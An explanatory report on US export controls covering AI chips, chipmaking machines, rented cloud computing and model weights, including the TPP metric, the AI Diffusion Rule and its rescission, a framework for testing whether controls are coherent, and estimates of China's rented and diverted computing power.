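# Coordinated controls on AI chips, cloud computing and model access

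## The AI supply chain and the controls placed on it

Export controls on artificial intelligence are government rules on who may obtain what is needed to build and run the strongest AI systems: the chips, the machines that make the chips, time on chips in someone else's data centre, and the trained models. The United States has written most of these rules, mainly to target China. Since October 2022, it has extended them from one stage of the supply chain to the next.

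A company barred from buying an AI chip can often get what the chip would have provided another way. It can rent the chip in a data centre abroad, pay to use a model that another company trained on such chips, or download a model that its developer gives away. Its government can also try to have the chip made at home. For that reason, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Department of Commerce office that writes these rules, controlled chipmaking machines along with chips from the start, as it recalled in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). Each of these options is a route, meaning one complete way to obtain an AI capability, and blocking one route may only push the restricted party (whoever the control shuts out) onto another.

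Chinese companies seem to have turned to renting chips abroad as the rules on sales to China tightened. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips over the same period. It attributes this to data centres there selling computing time to Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the hardware, though it grants that some of the chips probably went on to China. How much of the trade served such rentals cannot be determined from import figures alone. Whether a government can make its controls on chips, cloud computing and model access work together depends first on who holds each stage of the supply chain.

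### From the machine to the user

In June 2026, the US government reportedly restricted two American AI models because they could find and exploit security flaws in software.

The AI supply chain begins with the machines that make chips. Over hundreds of steps, they lay thin films on a silicon wafer, print patterns on them, etch the patterns and measure the result. Five companies dominate the market for these machines: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands. *Beyond Chips*, published by the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, puts the American share of the industry's value added in 2024 at 41 per cent and those of Europe and Japan at 24 per cent each. These shares understate ASML's hold on the industry, because it alone sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and the other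 four companies offer no substitute.

Chip design is even more concentrated. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia accounted for 67 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, Google for 18 per cent and Amazon for 11 per cent. All other companies, including China's Huawei, accounted for about 4 per cent. These shares evidently count chips by supplier, so an Nvidia chip counts as Nvidia's whether it is in Texas or Malaysia. The American Action Forum's conclusion that US firms control most of the world's capacity is therefore too strong. Designers also need specialised software, and BIS clarified in December 2024 that a key that unlocks such software falls under the same control as the software.

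Nvidia, Google and Amazon have other companies make these chips, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Huawei relies on SMIC, in mainland China. Factories that make chips to other companies' designs are called foundries. Since January 2025, BIS has used them as checkpoints under the rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A foundry that receives an advanced design from a company without approved or authorised status must presume that the chip is a restricted data-centre chip until it can show otherwise. BIS has since narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

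Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. As the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, points out, Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips contain the same processor die. The H200 is better at running trained models because it has six memory stacks of a more advanced kind, while the H100 has five. Packaging joins the processor and memory into one part. TSMC also does much of this work, alongside specialist assembly firms such as ASE and Amkor.

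The finished chips go into servers in data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest companies that rent out this computing capacity. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, report that two countries control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, the most capable models of the day. They treat the United States and China as the producers.

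Data centres fit awkwardly into export law because a customer with remote access can use chips in another company's building without receiving any chip, program or blueprint. BIS therefore used to advise that its rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity, as the law firm WilmerHale recounts in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The remote access rule of November 2026 departs from that advice for AI chips.

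In a training run, thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, until the model predicts its training data well. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of training frontier models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and few developers can keep up. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI; DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are prominent in China. Some companies operate at several stages of the supply chain. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centres and trains models. Marciniak (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that a company in that position can reserve scarce processors for itself and give cloud credits to smaller developers.

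### Closed weights, open weights and distillation

Everything in the supply chain before the model weights is heavy, expensive and slow to copy. The weights are a file, and what a government can still control depends on what the developer does with it.

A closed-weight model is one whose weights stay on servers the developer controls. Users send requests over the internet, and the model runs on the provider's chips and returns an answer. The developer can refuse a customer or cut everyone off. Anthropic cut everyone off in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required licences before any foreign person could use the company's two most advanced models and Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones.

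Anyone can download a model with open weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Users then no longer depend on the developer, but they still need chips to run the model. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needs 35 of them just to hold the weights, or about half as many if each weight is compressed to half a byte.

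A user of Kimi K3 also gets a less capable model than the best available. In a joint test by British and American government institutes, summarised by Woodward and Rogoyski, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times. The testers had switched off safeguards around the closed models, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of them than the testers did.

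Distillation can copy some of a closed model's abilities without access to its weights. The copier asks the stronger model many questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. In the textbook version, the weaker model also learns from the probabilities that the stronger one assigns to every possible next word. Customers of a service usually see only the text, which carries less information but can still be used to train another model.

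### Licences, countries and foreign-made goods

American controls on all these stages rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which list the controlled items and state when an exporter needs a government licence for a transaction. The requirement may depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it (BIS keeps an Entity List of named companies and organisations), or what the recipient will do with it (an end-use control). The rules also apply after the first sale, to reexports from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a country.

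How restrictive a licence requirement is depends largely on how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application without a presumption either way. In October 2023, BIS (2023) set a presumption of denial for advanced chips bound for Macau or for Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It set a presumption of approval for most other buyers that needed a licence. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but kept the licence requirement.

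If a company has its headquarters or its ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, an exporter needs a licence to supply it anywhere in the world, including at its offices in other countries. This rule has applied since November 2023, and BIS restated it in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so controls that applied only to goods leaving American ports would reach few of them. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. A chip from a Taiwanese foundry that uses Applied Materials machines can therefore fall under the EAR. BIS decides how broad each version of the rule is, writing it for particular combinations of goods, destinations, recipients and uses. It wrote two versions for advanced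 chips and supercomputers in October 2022. In December 2024 it added versions for foreign chipmaking machines, which cover even a machine whose only American connection is an essential component, such as a chip, that nobody could have produced without US technology. The rule has practical force because foreign chip factories still need American machines.

### Total processing performance

To say which chips need a licence, BIS needs a number. Its main one is total processing performance (TPP):

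TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers count this as two operations, so the figure they advertise, in trillions of operations per second, is 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is the size in bits of the numbers in the calculation.

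Nvidia's datasheet for the most powerful version of the H100 lists 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, assuming the chip can skip zeros that appear in a regular pattern. BIS counts operations without this shortcut, which halves the figure to 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. At 16 bits the chip does half as many operations on numbers twice as long, so its TPP is again 15,832. Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, a manufacturer cannot move a chip across the threshold by quoting its speed on longer or shorter numbers.

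Since October 2023, a data-centre chip has fallen into the most tightly controlled class if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92 (Mondaq, *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment*, 2023). Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a buyer could use three chips with a TPP of 1,600 in place of one with a TPP of 4,800. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 now avoids this class only if it is larger than about 270 square millimetres, and many chips that do avoid it fall into a lower class with its own thresholds. The Institute for Progress places the H100 and H200 almost ten times above the threshold, which is correct for the 1,600 threshold, but their TPP is only 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold.

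Total processing performance (TPP) does not measure memory. The H100 and H200 have the same processor die and therefore the same TPP, but the H200 runs trained models better because of its memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security has controlled high-bandwidth memory separately since December 2024.

### The controls by date

Morrison Foerster describes an expansion since 2022 that has come in fits and starts, and the sequence bears the firm out.

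- **October 2022:** BIS issues the first controls on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them.
- **October 2023:** BIS revises the chip thresholds and extends the controls to more countries.
- **December 2024:** BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and further chipmaking equipment.
- **January 2025:** BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide chip licensing and a control on some closed model weights.
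- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **January 2026:** BIS adopts case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau.
- **June 2026:** The Commerce Department requires licences for foreign access to two Anthropic models.
- **November 2026:** BIS restricts remote access to advanced chips and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The November rule also removed the general control on model weights, which BIS had never enforced. Five months earlier, the same department had restricted two specific models by order.

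## What makes a set of controls coherent

Controls on chips, rented computing and models can all be in force and still achieve little. A set of controls is coherent if it leaves no easy route open, uses matching thresholds and definitions, and serves one stated aim. The reasons for these requirements are clearer after separating controls that apply one after another along a single route from controls that block different routes to the same thing. Proponents of "layered" controls often do not distinguish the two clearly.

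### Hurdles and alternative routes

Suppose a Chinese company sets up a front company in Malaysia to order American AI chips. The front company may have to get past the exporter's check on its ownership, a customs inspection and a later visit to the data centre where the chips should be. The attempt fails if any of these stops it. But the Chinese company could instead rent chips or pay for a model service. If a different control covers each of these three routes, the company needs only one control to fail.

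Equally effective controls stop far more attempts when a company must get past all of them on one route than when each covers a separate route. Suppose each of three controls stops 80 per cent of attempts, independently of the others. If all three are on the same route, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent, of attempts succeed. If they are on separate routes, the probability that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so a company that tries every route finds at least one open 48.8 per cent of the time.

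The value of an extra control also depends on whether the controls are on the same route or on separate ones. Out of 100 attempts on one route, the first control stops 80, the second 16 and the third about 3, so each adds less than the one before. With three separate routes, controlling only one or two doesn't lower the company's chance of success, because it can still use an uncontrolled route. Adding a control to the last route lowers that chance from 100 per cent to 48.8 per cent. Officials who have controlled two routes and see no effect may wrongly conclude that such controls do not work.

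Treating hurdles as independent tends to overstate how well they work. If the exporter, the customs officer and the inspector all rely on the same forged ownership papers, a company that fools one of them fools them all, and three hurdles let through 20 per cent of attempts, the same as one. A shared weakness has the opposite effect on separate routes. If the three guards always hold or fail together, the chance of finding an open route drops from 48.8 to 20 per cent. Even with independent hurdles, where each attempt has a 0.8 per cent chance of success, a company that makes 100 independent attempts has a 55 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A row of hurdles therefore works best where a failed attempt has consequences for the company, such as a seized shipment.

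In *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, argued for combining thresholds on the computing power available for training, limits on inference (running a trained model to answer queries) and checks on who reaches frontier systems through the cloud. It claimed that an adversary would find it significantly harder to get around all three than one or two. It gave no figures, and whether the claim holds depends on what the adversary wants.

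A company that wants to use a closed American model has to pass the identity check and stay within the query limits, but the training threshold doesn't affect it. A company that wants to train its own model on rented chips faces the identity check and the training threshold, but no query limits. Only distillation can face all three controls, because it requires both a large number of queries and computing power for training, and the threshold applies only if the training run is large enough. A company that downloads open weights and runs them on its own chips faces none of the three. Chatham House is therefore right about some routes, above all distillation, but wrong about an adversary who can pick whichever goal is easiest to reach.

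Chatham House also cautions that if countries adopt the layers separately, gaps open between their jurisdictions. A country that doesn't take part gives the restricted party a way around all the controls at once.

A control at one stage can also hinder access at another. For example, BIS published licence conditions in the Federal Register in January 2026 for certain chips bound for China and Macau. They require the buyer to screen its remote users and keep out unauthorised ones, so a condition on selling the chips also restricts who can rent them.

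### What closing a route is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. A restricted party can obtain units of computing power by four routes.

| Route | Cost per unit | Units available |
|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | 1.0 | Unlimited |
| Renting chips | 1.2 | 40 |
| Diverted chips | 1.5 | 20 |
| Chips made at home | 2.0 | 30 |

It uses the cheapest route first and moves to the next when that runs out. The last column below shows what it pays for 30 units.

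| Routes closed | Cheapest unit | Units available | Cost of 30 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | Unlimited | 30 |
| Rental | 1.0 | Unlimited | 30 |
| Purchase | 1.2 | 90 | 36 |
| Purchase and diversion | 1.2 | 70 | 36 |
| Purchase and rental | 1.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Purchase, rental and diversion | 2.0 | 30 | 60 |

A ban on rental alone doesn't raise the party's costs, because the party can keep buying chips. If the government has already closed off purchase, the same ban raises the party's costs by 14, from 36 to 50. If the government has closed off both purchase and diversion, the ban raises them by 24, from 36 to 60. Each control is worth more when the others are in place, and an agency that judged the rental ban in isolation would score it at zero.

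Home production limits what the whole package can do. Because the government has no control over it, no combination of bans pushes the price above 2.0 or the supply below 30 units. A party that needs 25 units can still get them all at twice the price, but one that needs 100 cannot get that many at any price. If home capacity grew from 30 units to 90, the complete package would leave as many units available as the ban on purchase alone does now, though at a higher price. Open weights limit controls on models in a similar way.

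The example overstates how well the package would work. It holds capacity fixed, but a higher price would attract more smugglers and more investment in domestic factories. It also assumes that each ban is complete, when the 80 per cent controls above are probably more realistic.

### Five tests

A set of controls can be tested for coherence in five ways.

1. No cheap route stays open. What counts is the cost of the cheapest route that remains, however many controls stand on the others. In *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, the former US intelligence officer Christian Chung describes reports that the Chinese company iFlytek and parts of Shenzhen University, which could not buy Nvidia's restricted chips, used H100-class chips through intermediaries on Amazon's cloud service.

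2. Thresholds match. The line drawn at one stage should correspond to the same capability as the line drawn at the next. According to Chung, the United States lets older deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which print coarser patterns than ASML's extreme ultraviolet ones, into China if the buyer does not use them for chips of the 14-nanometre generation or newer. Some industry experts say that these machines can make Huawei's AI chips at 7 nanometres. If they are right, the control on machines permits the tool for making a chip that the control on chips would keep out.

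3. All the controls define the restricted party in the same way. The advanced chip rules turn on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, while the Entity List works by name. BIS extended certain list-based controls to affiliates of listed companies and then suspended the extension for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless it prolonged the suspension, as the notice by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) records. During the suspension, a foreign affiliate of a listed Chinese company could need a licence for an advanced chip because of its parent's headquarters, and yet buy other goods that the parent could not.

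4. Timing matches. If controls start on different dates, the restricted party can stock up through the route that closes last. Chips bought in the gap keep working for years after it has closed.

5. The controls serve one aim. A government that wants to deny China computing power will close routes that a government seeking revenue or bargaining power will leave open. Washington agreed to suspend the rule on affiliates in exchange for China's suspension of its controls on rare earths, and Chung takes this as a sign that it regards such controls as tradeable.

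Mismatched thresholds, definitions and dates matter because each can create an easy way around the controls. Until a government has settled what the controls are meant to achieve, nobody can say which of these routes need closing or for whom.

### The case for a package

The argument for designing controls together is that a restricted party that loses one route will turn to another, as iFlytek apparently did. But a government may prefer one route to another, since a company keeps the chips it owns but can lose rented access overnight. Chung proposes that American companies lease computing power to Chinese customers instead of selling them chips, so that Washington can cut them off in a crisis. On this view, a coherent set of controls can leave rental open, provided that someone checks the renters.

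A single control can achieve a good deal if it applies to the largest route, but it does nothing if it applies to a minor one while the largest stays open. The next step in the argument, that one control on its own achieves little, therefore goes too far as a general claim. Chung compares the present system to whack-a-mole, in which BIS adds companies to its list while new front companies appear faster than it can respond. But in the invented example, closing purchase alone cut supply from unlimited to 90 units. Chatham House, which is sceptical of relying on chip controls, accepts that there is evidence that they limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

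A package also needs a controller with power over the most important routes. No American agency can recall a published model or close a Chinese factory, and other supplying countries may decline to follow. If a route stays open, lawful customers everywhere bear the burden of the full package, while the restricted party bears only the expense of using that route. The strength of this objection depends on how much the route can supply. If it supplies 30 units to a party that needs 100, the package still blocks most of what that party needs.

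Supporters can also argue that a joint design costs companies less than separate rules, since they can keep one set of records and ask customers one set of questions. In practice, each layer tends to add its own duties. An exporter has to classify the chip, a data centre has to vet its staff and tenants, and a model developer has to secure its weights. Nearly all of this work concerns customers who were never going to break the rules. If one order in 200 is an attempt at diversion, companies check 199 lawful orders for each unlawful one. New entrants can't spread the expense over many data centres as large cloud companies can.

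Shared definitions remove gaps between controls, but they also raise the hardest objection, which is that one wrong definition affects every control. A Chinese group could move its headquarters and ultimate parent company to Singapore while the same people went on running it. If the controls on chips, rented computing and model weights all applied only to companies headquartered in China, the group would escape all of them at once. If one control were based on headquarters, another on ownership and a third on the users' nationality, at least one would probably still apply. A partial answer is to use one definition of the restricted party but several independent kinds of evidence to find out who meets it, such as ownership records, payment details and patterns of use. This protects against false papers but not against a definition that covers the wrong companies, so a package also needs a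 quick way to correct its definition.

### What the AI Diffusion Rule contained

The United States came closest to a single package of controls with the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS published it in the last days of the Biden administration, and it covered chips, large computing clusters and closed model weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) called the rule's controls and exceptions arguably the most complex that BIS had ever issued.

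BIS required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, then relaxed the requirement for some countries. Lawyers and analysts sorted the countries into three tiers.

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore | Macau and Country Group D:5, including China |
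| Advanced chips | No licence for companies based there, after a one-time certification | Presumption of approval up to a national cap, then denial | Presumption of denial |
| Small orders | No licence | No licence up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | No exemption |
| Controlled model weights | No licence if the storage is secure | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

The cap for a Tier 2 country was 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP per chip. A government that gave Washington certain assurances could have its cap doubled. The exemption for small orders was 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,699 H100s. BIS counted a group's subsidiaries as one buyer, so a company could not multiply its allowance by ordering through several of them.

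Anyone who wanted more had to become a "validated end user", a data-centre company that BIS had vetted in advance. A company from Tier 1 could apply once and then build in most of the world, as long as it kept at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in Tier 1 countries and put no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. Other companies outside Tier 3 could apply country by country. The operative text, archived as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), let each of these companies reach 5.064 billion TPP per country by 2027, which is about 320,000 H100s and more than six times the cap for a whole Tier 2 country. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS explained that chips in validated data centres did not count against the national cap, so a Tier 2 country could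 in principle host far more computing power than its cap.

In return, the companies accepted security conditions. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts 19 requirements. A data centre had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and have an outside assessor confirm this every year. Its server areas could have no windows. It had to report its chips twice a year, vet staff who entered unescorted, and remove any reliance on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies. Controlled weights had to be stored on dedicated devices. If an outsider could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow, reviewed interface.

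The control on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie put this at roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of early 2025. BIS exempted open weights, and it also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best open model, so the effective threshold rose whenever someone released a stronger open model. A closed model built on an open one was controlled only if its developer's additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. BIS also applied a version of the foreign direct product rule to weights, so a model trained on controlled chips in Paris or Dubai fell under American law.

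### The rule against the five tests

The Diffusion Rule was most coherent in its definitions. Its provisions on chips, small orders, model weights and validated data centres all classified companies by where they or their ultimate parents had their headquarters, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia got the same treatment at each stage. Exporters lost that clarity when BIS dropped the rule. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the rollback left it unclear whether exporters still needed a licence to supply such subsidiaries. BIS did not confirm that they did until 31 May 2026.

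BIS's thresholds matched in some places and not in others. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that peak, 1,699 H100s, the limit on a single year's small orders, need about 4.7 years to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold for a controlled model. Those two thresholds fit together well, because nobody could have trained a controlled model in a useful time on one year's small orders. A full national cap of 49,900 H100s would have reached 10^26 operations in about 59 days if one company had assembled all the chips in one cluster. BIS had to rely on licence reviews and its control of the weights to guard against that.

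CSIS makes a different complaint about the caps: an allocation that looked generous would soon have felt tight, because 50,000 H100s correspond to only about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips. But BIS set the cap in computing power, so the smaller number of newer chips would have done the same work. A Tier 2 country's allocation would have shrunk relative to what the leading developers had, which CSIS reads as intended.

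The controls left several easy ways to get computing power. Orders under the small-order exemption did not count against the national cap, so ten unrelated buyers that each ordered the maximum for three years would have brought in 50,970 H100s, slightly more than the cap. Renting left a larger gap. BIS forbade validated data centres to train a controlled model for a customer from outside Tier 1, but it expressly allowed them to rent out chips for inference and to offer models as a service. It said it would stop this only if it imposed equivalent limits on data centres in the United States. Renters could also carry out training runs below the threshold. On the same 40 per cent assumption, a Chinese company that rented 10,000 H100s for 90 days would have performed about 3 × 10^25 operations. That is more than the 10^25 at which CSIS places GPT-4, but less than a third of the threshold. The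 remote access rule of November 2026 sets a much lower limit, access to 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Developers could also escape the control by publishing their models, because BIS exempted the intentional release of weights from every provision. CSIS saw this as an incentive for Tier 2 developers to open their models, but noted that few of them had enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations, so they would have had to rent computing power. A data centre could not know beforehand whether a customer would really publish the result, and might have refused to serve them.

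The rule's deliberate delays weakened it. GAO, the audit office of Congress, lists an effective date of 13 January 2025 and a general compliance date of 15 May 2025, but certain provisions did not require compliance until 15 January 2026. These included the core of the security conditions, so chips could reach a data centre eight months before the protections had to be in place. Buyers in countries that had faced no licence requirement also had four months to stock up, and because BIS counted licensed chips, those imports would apparently have stayed outside the cap. BIS justified the delay by its duty to make transparent and predictable rules and by the need to hear comments. That is a fair reason, and it shows that good administrative practice can conflict with tight control.

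Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* describes at least two aims: BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from strategic competitors and to spread it within an ecosystem structured by the United States. These aims were compatible for a vetted data centre in a friendly country, but harder to reconcile for Poland and the Baltic states, close allies that the rule still capped. CSIS suspects that BIS also unofficially considered whether a country could enforce re-export controls as strictly as the United States wanted. If so, BIS was ranking countries by the risk of diversion, although many of them thought it was ranking them by how friendly they were to the United States.

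### Defence, objections and abandonment

BIS justified the controls by citing both the dangers and the benefits of advanced models. American agencies had judged that these models could help people without expert training develop weapons of mass destruction and could support powerful cyberattacks, while the same models promised gains in health care and education when used by vetted parties. A three-year cap would let industry plan. *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, by the law firm Akin, explains how security conditions completed the design. They applied where companies stored advanced models or built large clusters in riskier places abroad.

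CSIS criticised the rule but also gave the fullest account of how it might have succeeded. The caps would have left fewer spare chips for smugglers to divert. Data centres in Tier 2 countries carry heavy debts and need tenants quickly, so an operator still waiting for approval would have leased its halls to an American cloud company that already had it. Customers would then have built their software on American services, and moving to Huawei would have become more expensive each year. The limits on where American companies could build would have had little effect on them at first, because more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was in the United States and over three-quarters was in Tier 1. Some Tier 2 countries would also have gained a small-order exemption, including parts of the Middle East and Central Asia where buyers had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip.

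*AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul* (Hoefer, 2025) offered a milder defence of the rule. Hoefer, a government relations strategist in Washington, saw it as an imperfect attempt at balance and feared that the Trump administration would replace it with something broader and more unilateral. He argued that companies would then shift their work to other jurisdictions and have less reason to comply, and that the US government would know less about where models were going. This is a reasonable warning about broad controls, but it also applies to the rule he was defending, which imposed a worldwide licence requirement without the agreement of most countries.

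Industry and allies objected to any caps. Nvidia and AMD argued that the limits could push countries towards Chinese technology, as ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reports. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the rule had led 120 countries to doubt that they could rely on the United States for AI. The European Commission said that EU members should be able to buy advanced chips without limits. Only ten of the 27 were in Tier 1, so the rule would have divided the single market.

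The chipmakers had sales to protect, and China could not have filled the gap in the short run. CSIS cites a forecast of 1.8 million Huawei AI chips by the end of 2025, against 14.3 million more powerful ones in use in the United States. CSIS still took the longer-term danger seriously, and thought the arrangement would last only while compliance cost less than switching, rival chips remained inefficient, and China progressed more slowly than Washington expected. It expected Malaysia to suffer most, because the country's data-centre capacity was due to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. But ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was due to lease 628 megawatts of that, so the harm to Malaysia was closely connected to the rule's purpose.

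CSIS thought the Trump administration was more likely than not to keep and expand the rule. But on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. It told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The caps therefore never took effect, and neither the hopes for lock-in nor the fears of a turn to China were tested.

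The rule stayed on the books, however, because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. Pillsbury pointed out that companies had to judge for themselves how much risk they ran by ignoring it. Chatham House complained that countries in the supply chain faced uncertainty, as the administration loosened controls on some chips while Congress pushed to tighten them.

The promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule never got past a draft, which appeared in February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes tiers based on order size. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s, worth roughly 3,800 H100s, would have qualified for quick approval. Larger buyers would have had to accept on-site inspections by American officials, and buyers seeking 200,000 or more in one country would also have had to obtain assurances from their government and invest in AI infrastructure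 in the United States. The draft disappeared from the government's tracking system in March without explanation. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that BIS did not remove the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing until November 2026, in the same document that restricted remote access.

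## Chips and rented computing: controlling use after sale

An export licence for a chip covers its sale and delivery, but the owner can then sell time on the chip to anyone with an internet connection. BIS advised in January 2009 that its rules did not cover such services and reaffirmed that advice in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

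BIS came closer to controlling rentals in October 2023, when it extended its licence requirement to chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. But as the National Law Review points out, BIS did not say whether a chip could be "for" a company that only rented it. Many companies evidently assumed it could not.

A cloud provider can cut off a customer's access to rented chips, but this has little effect once the customer has finished training a model. A company that rents 10,000 chips for three months leaves with the finished weights, and cutting it off in the fourth month doesn't recover them. A cut-off disrupts inference more, because the company needs the chips every day to serve its users.

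### How much computing China rents

The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access gave China computing power equal to about 1 million H100s in 2026, or about 22 per cent of its total of 4.6 million. It forecasts that remote access will provide 2.8 million out of 8.8 million, or about 32 per cent, by the end of 2027. The totals include Chinese-made chips, lawful imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud services. ServerNews, a Russian trade site, reports the institute's figures in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

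*Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, also puts the rented share at roughly a fifth in November 2026. Rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. The article puts the rented share at a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, among clusters big enough to train the most advanced models.

The two estimates agree less than they appear to. If 1.2 million is a fifth of the total, China has about 6 million H100-equivalents, 30 per cent more than the institute counted. As recently as April, ChinaTalk had also put the rented share at more than a third. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, two writers made separate estimates, one by counting chips and the other by working back from what Chinese models need. Both got about 2.8 million, but the newsletter was confident of that number only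 to within an order of magnitude, mainly because nobody outside the trade knows how much China rents or smuggles. H100-equivalents are also a crude unit, because they compare chips by their peak speed at 8 bits and ignore memory.

Data centres are easier to count than chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres, follows several sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. ChinaTalk calculates from Epoch's data that the sites there with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor hold 94 per cent of the overseas capacity that Epoch links to Chinese tenants. If that is right, most of the known rental trade goes through a few landlords, which makes it much easier to police than smuggling.

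Chinese companies have also tried to buy chips for their own data centres abroad. According to documents released by the House of Representatives in November 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba applied to send 1.12 million H200s to sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. The chips would have roughly doubled the computing power that China gets from rentals.

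### Diversion and the Megaspeed case

Estimates of chip diversion are even weaker than estimates of renting, because diversion is hidden, while renting was done openly, with leases and invoices. One indirect sign of diversion is that Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. ChinaTalk notes that these developers could only have rented or smuggled such chips, but the traces do not show which they did.

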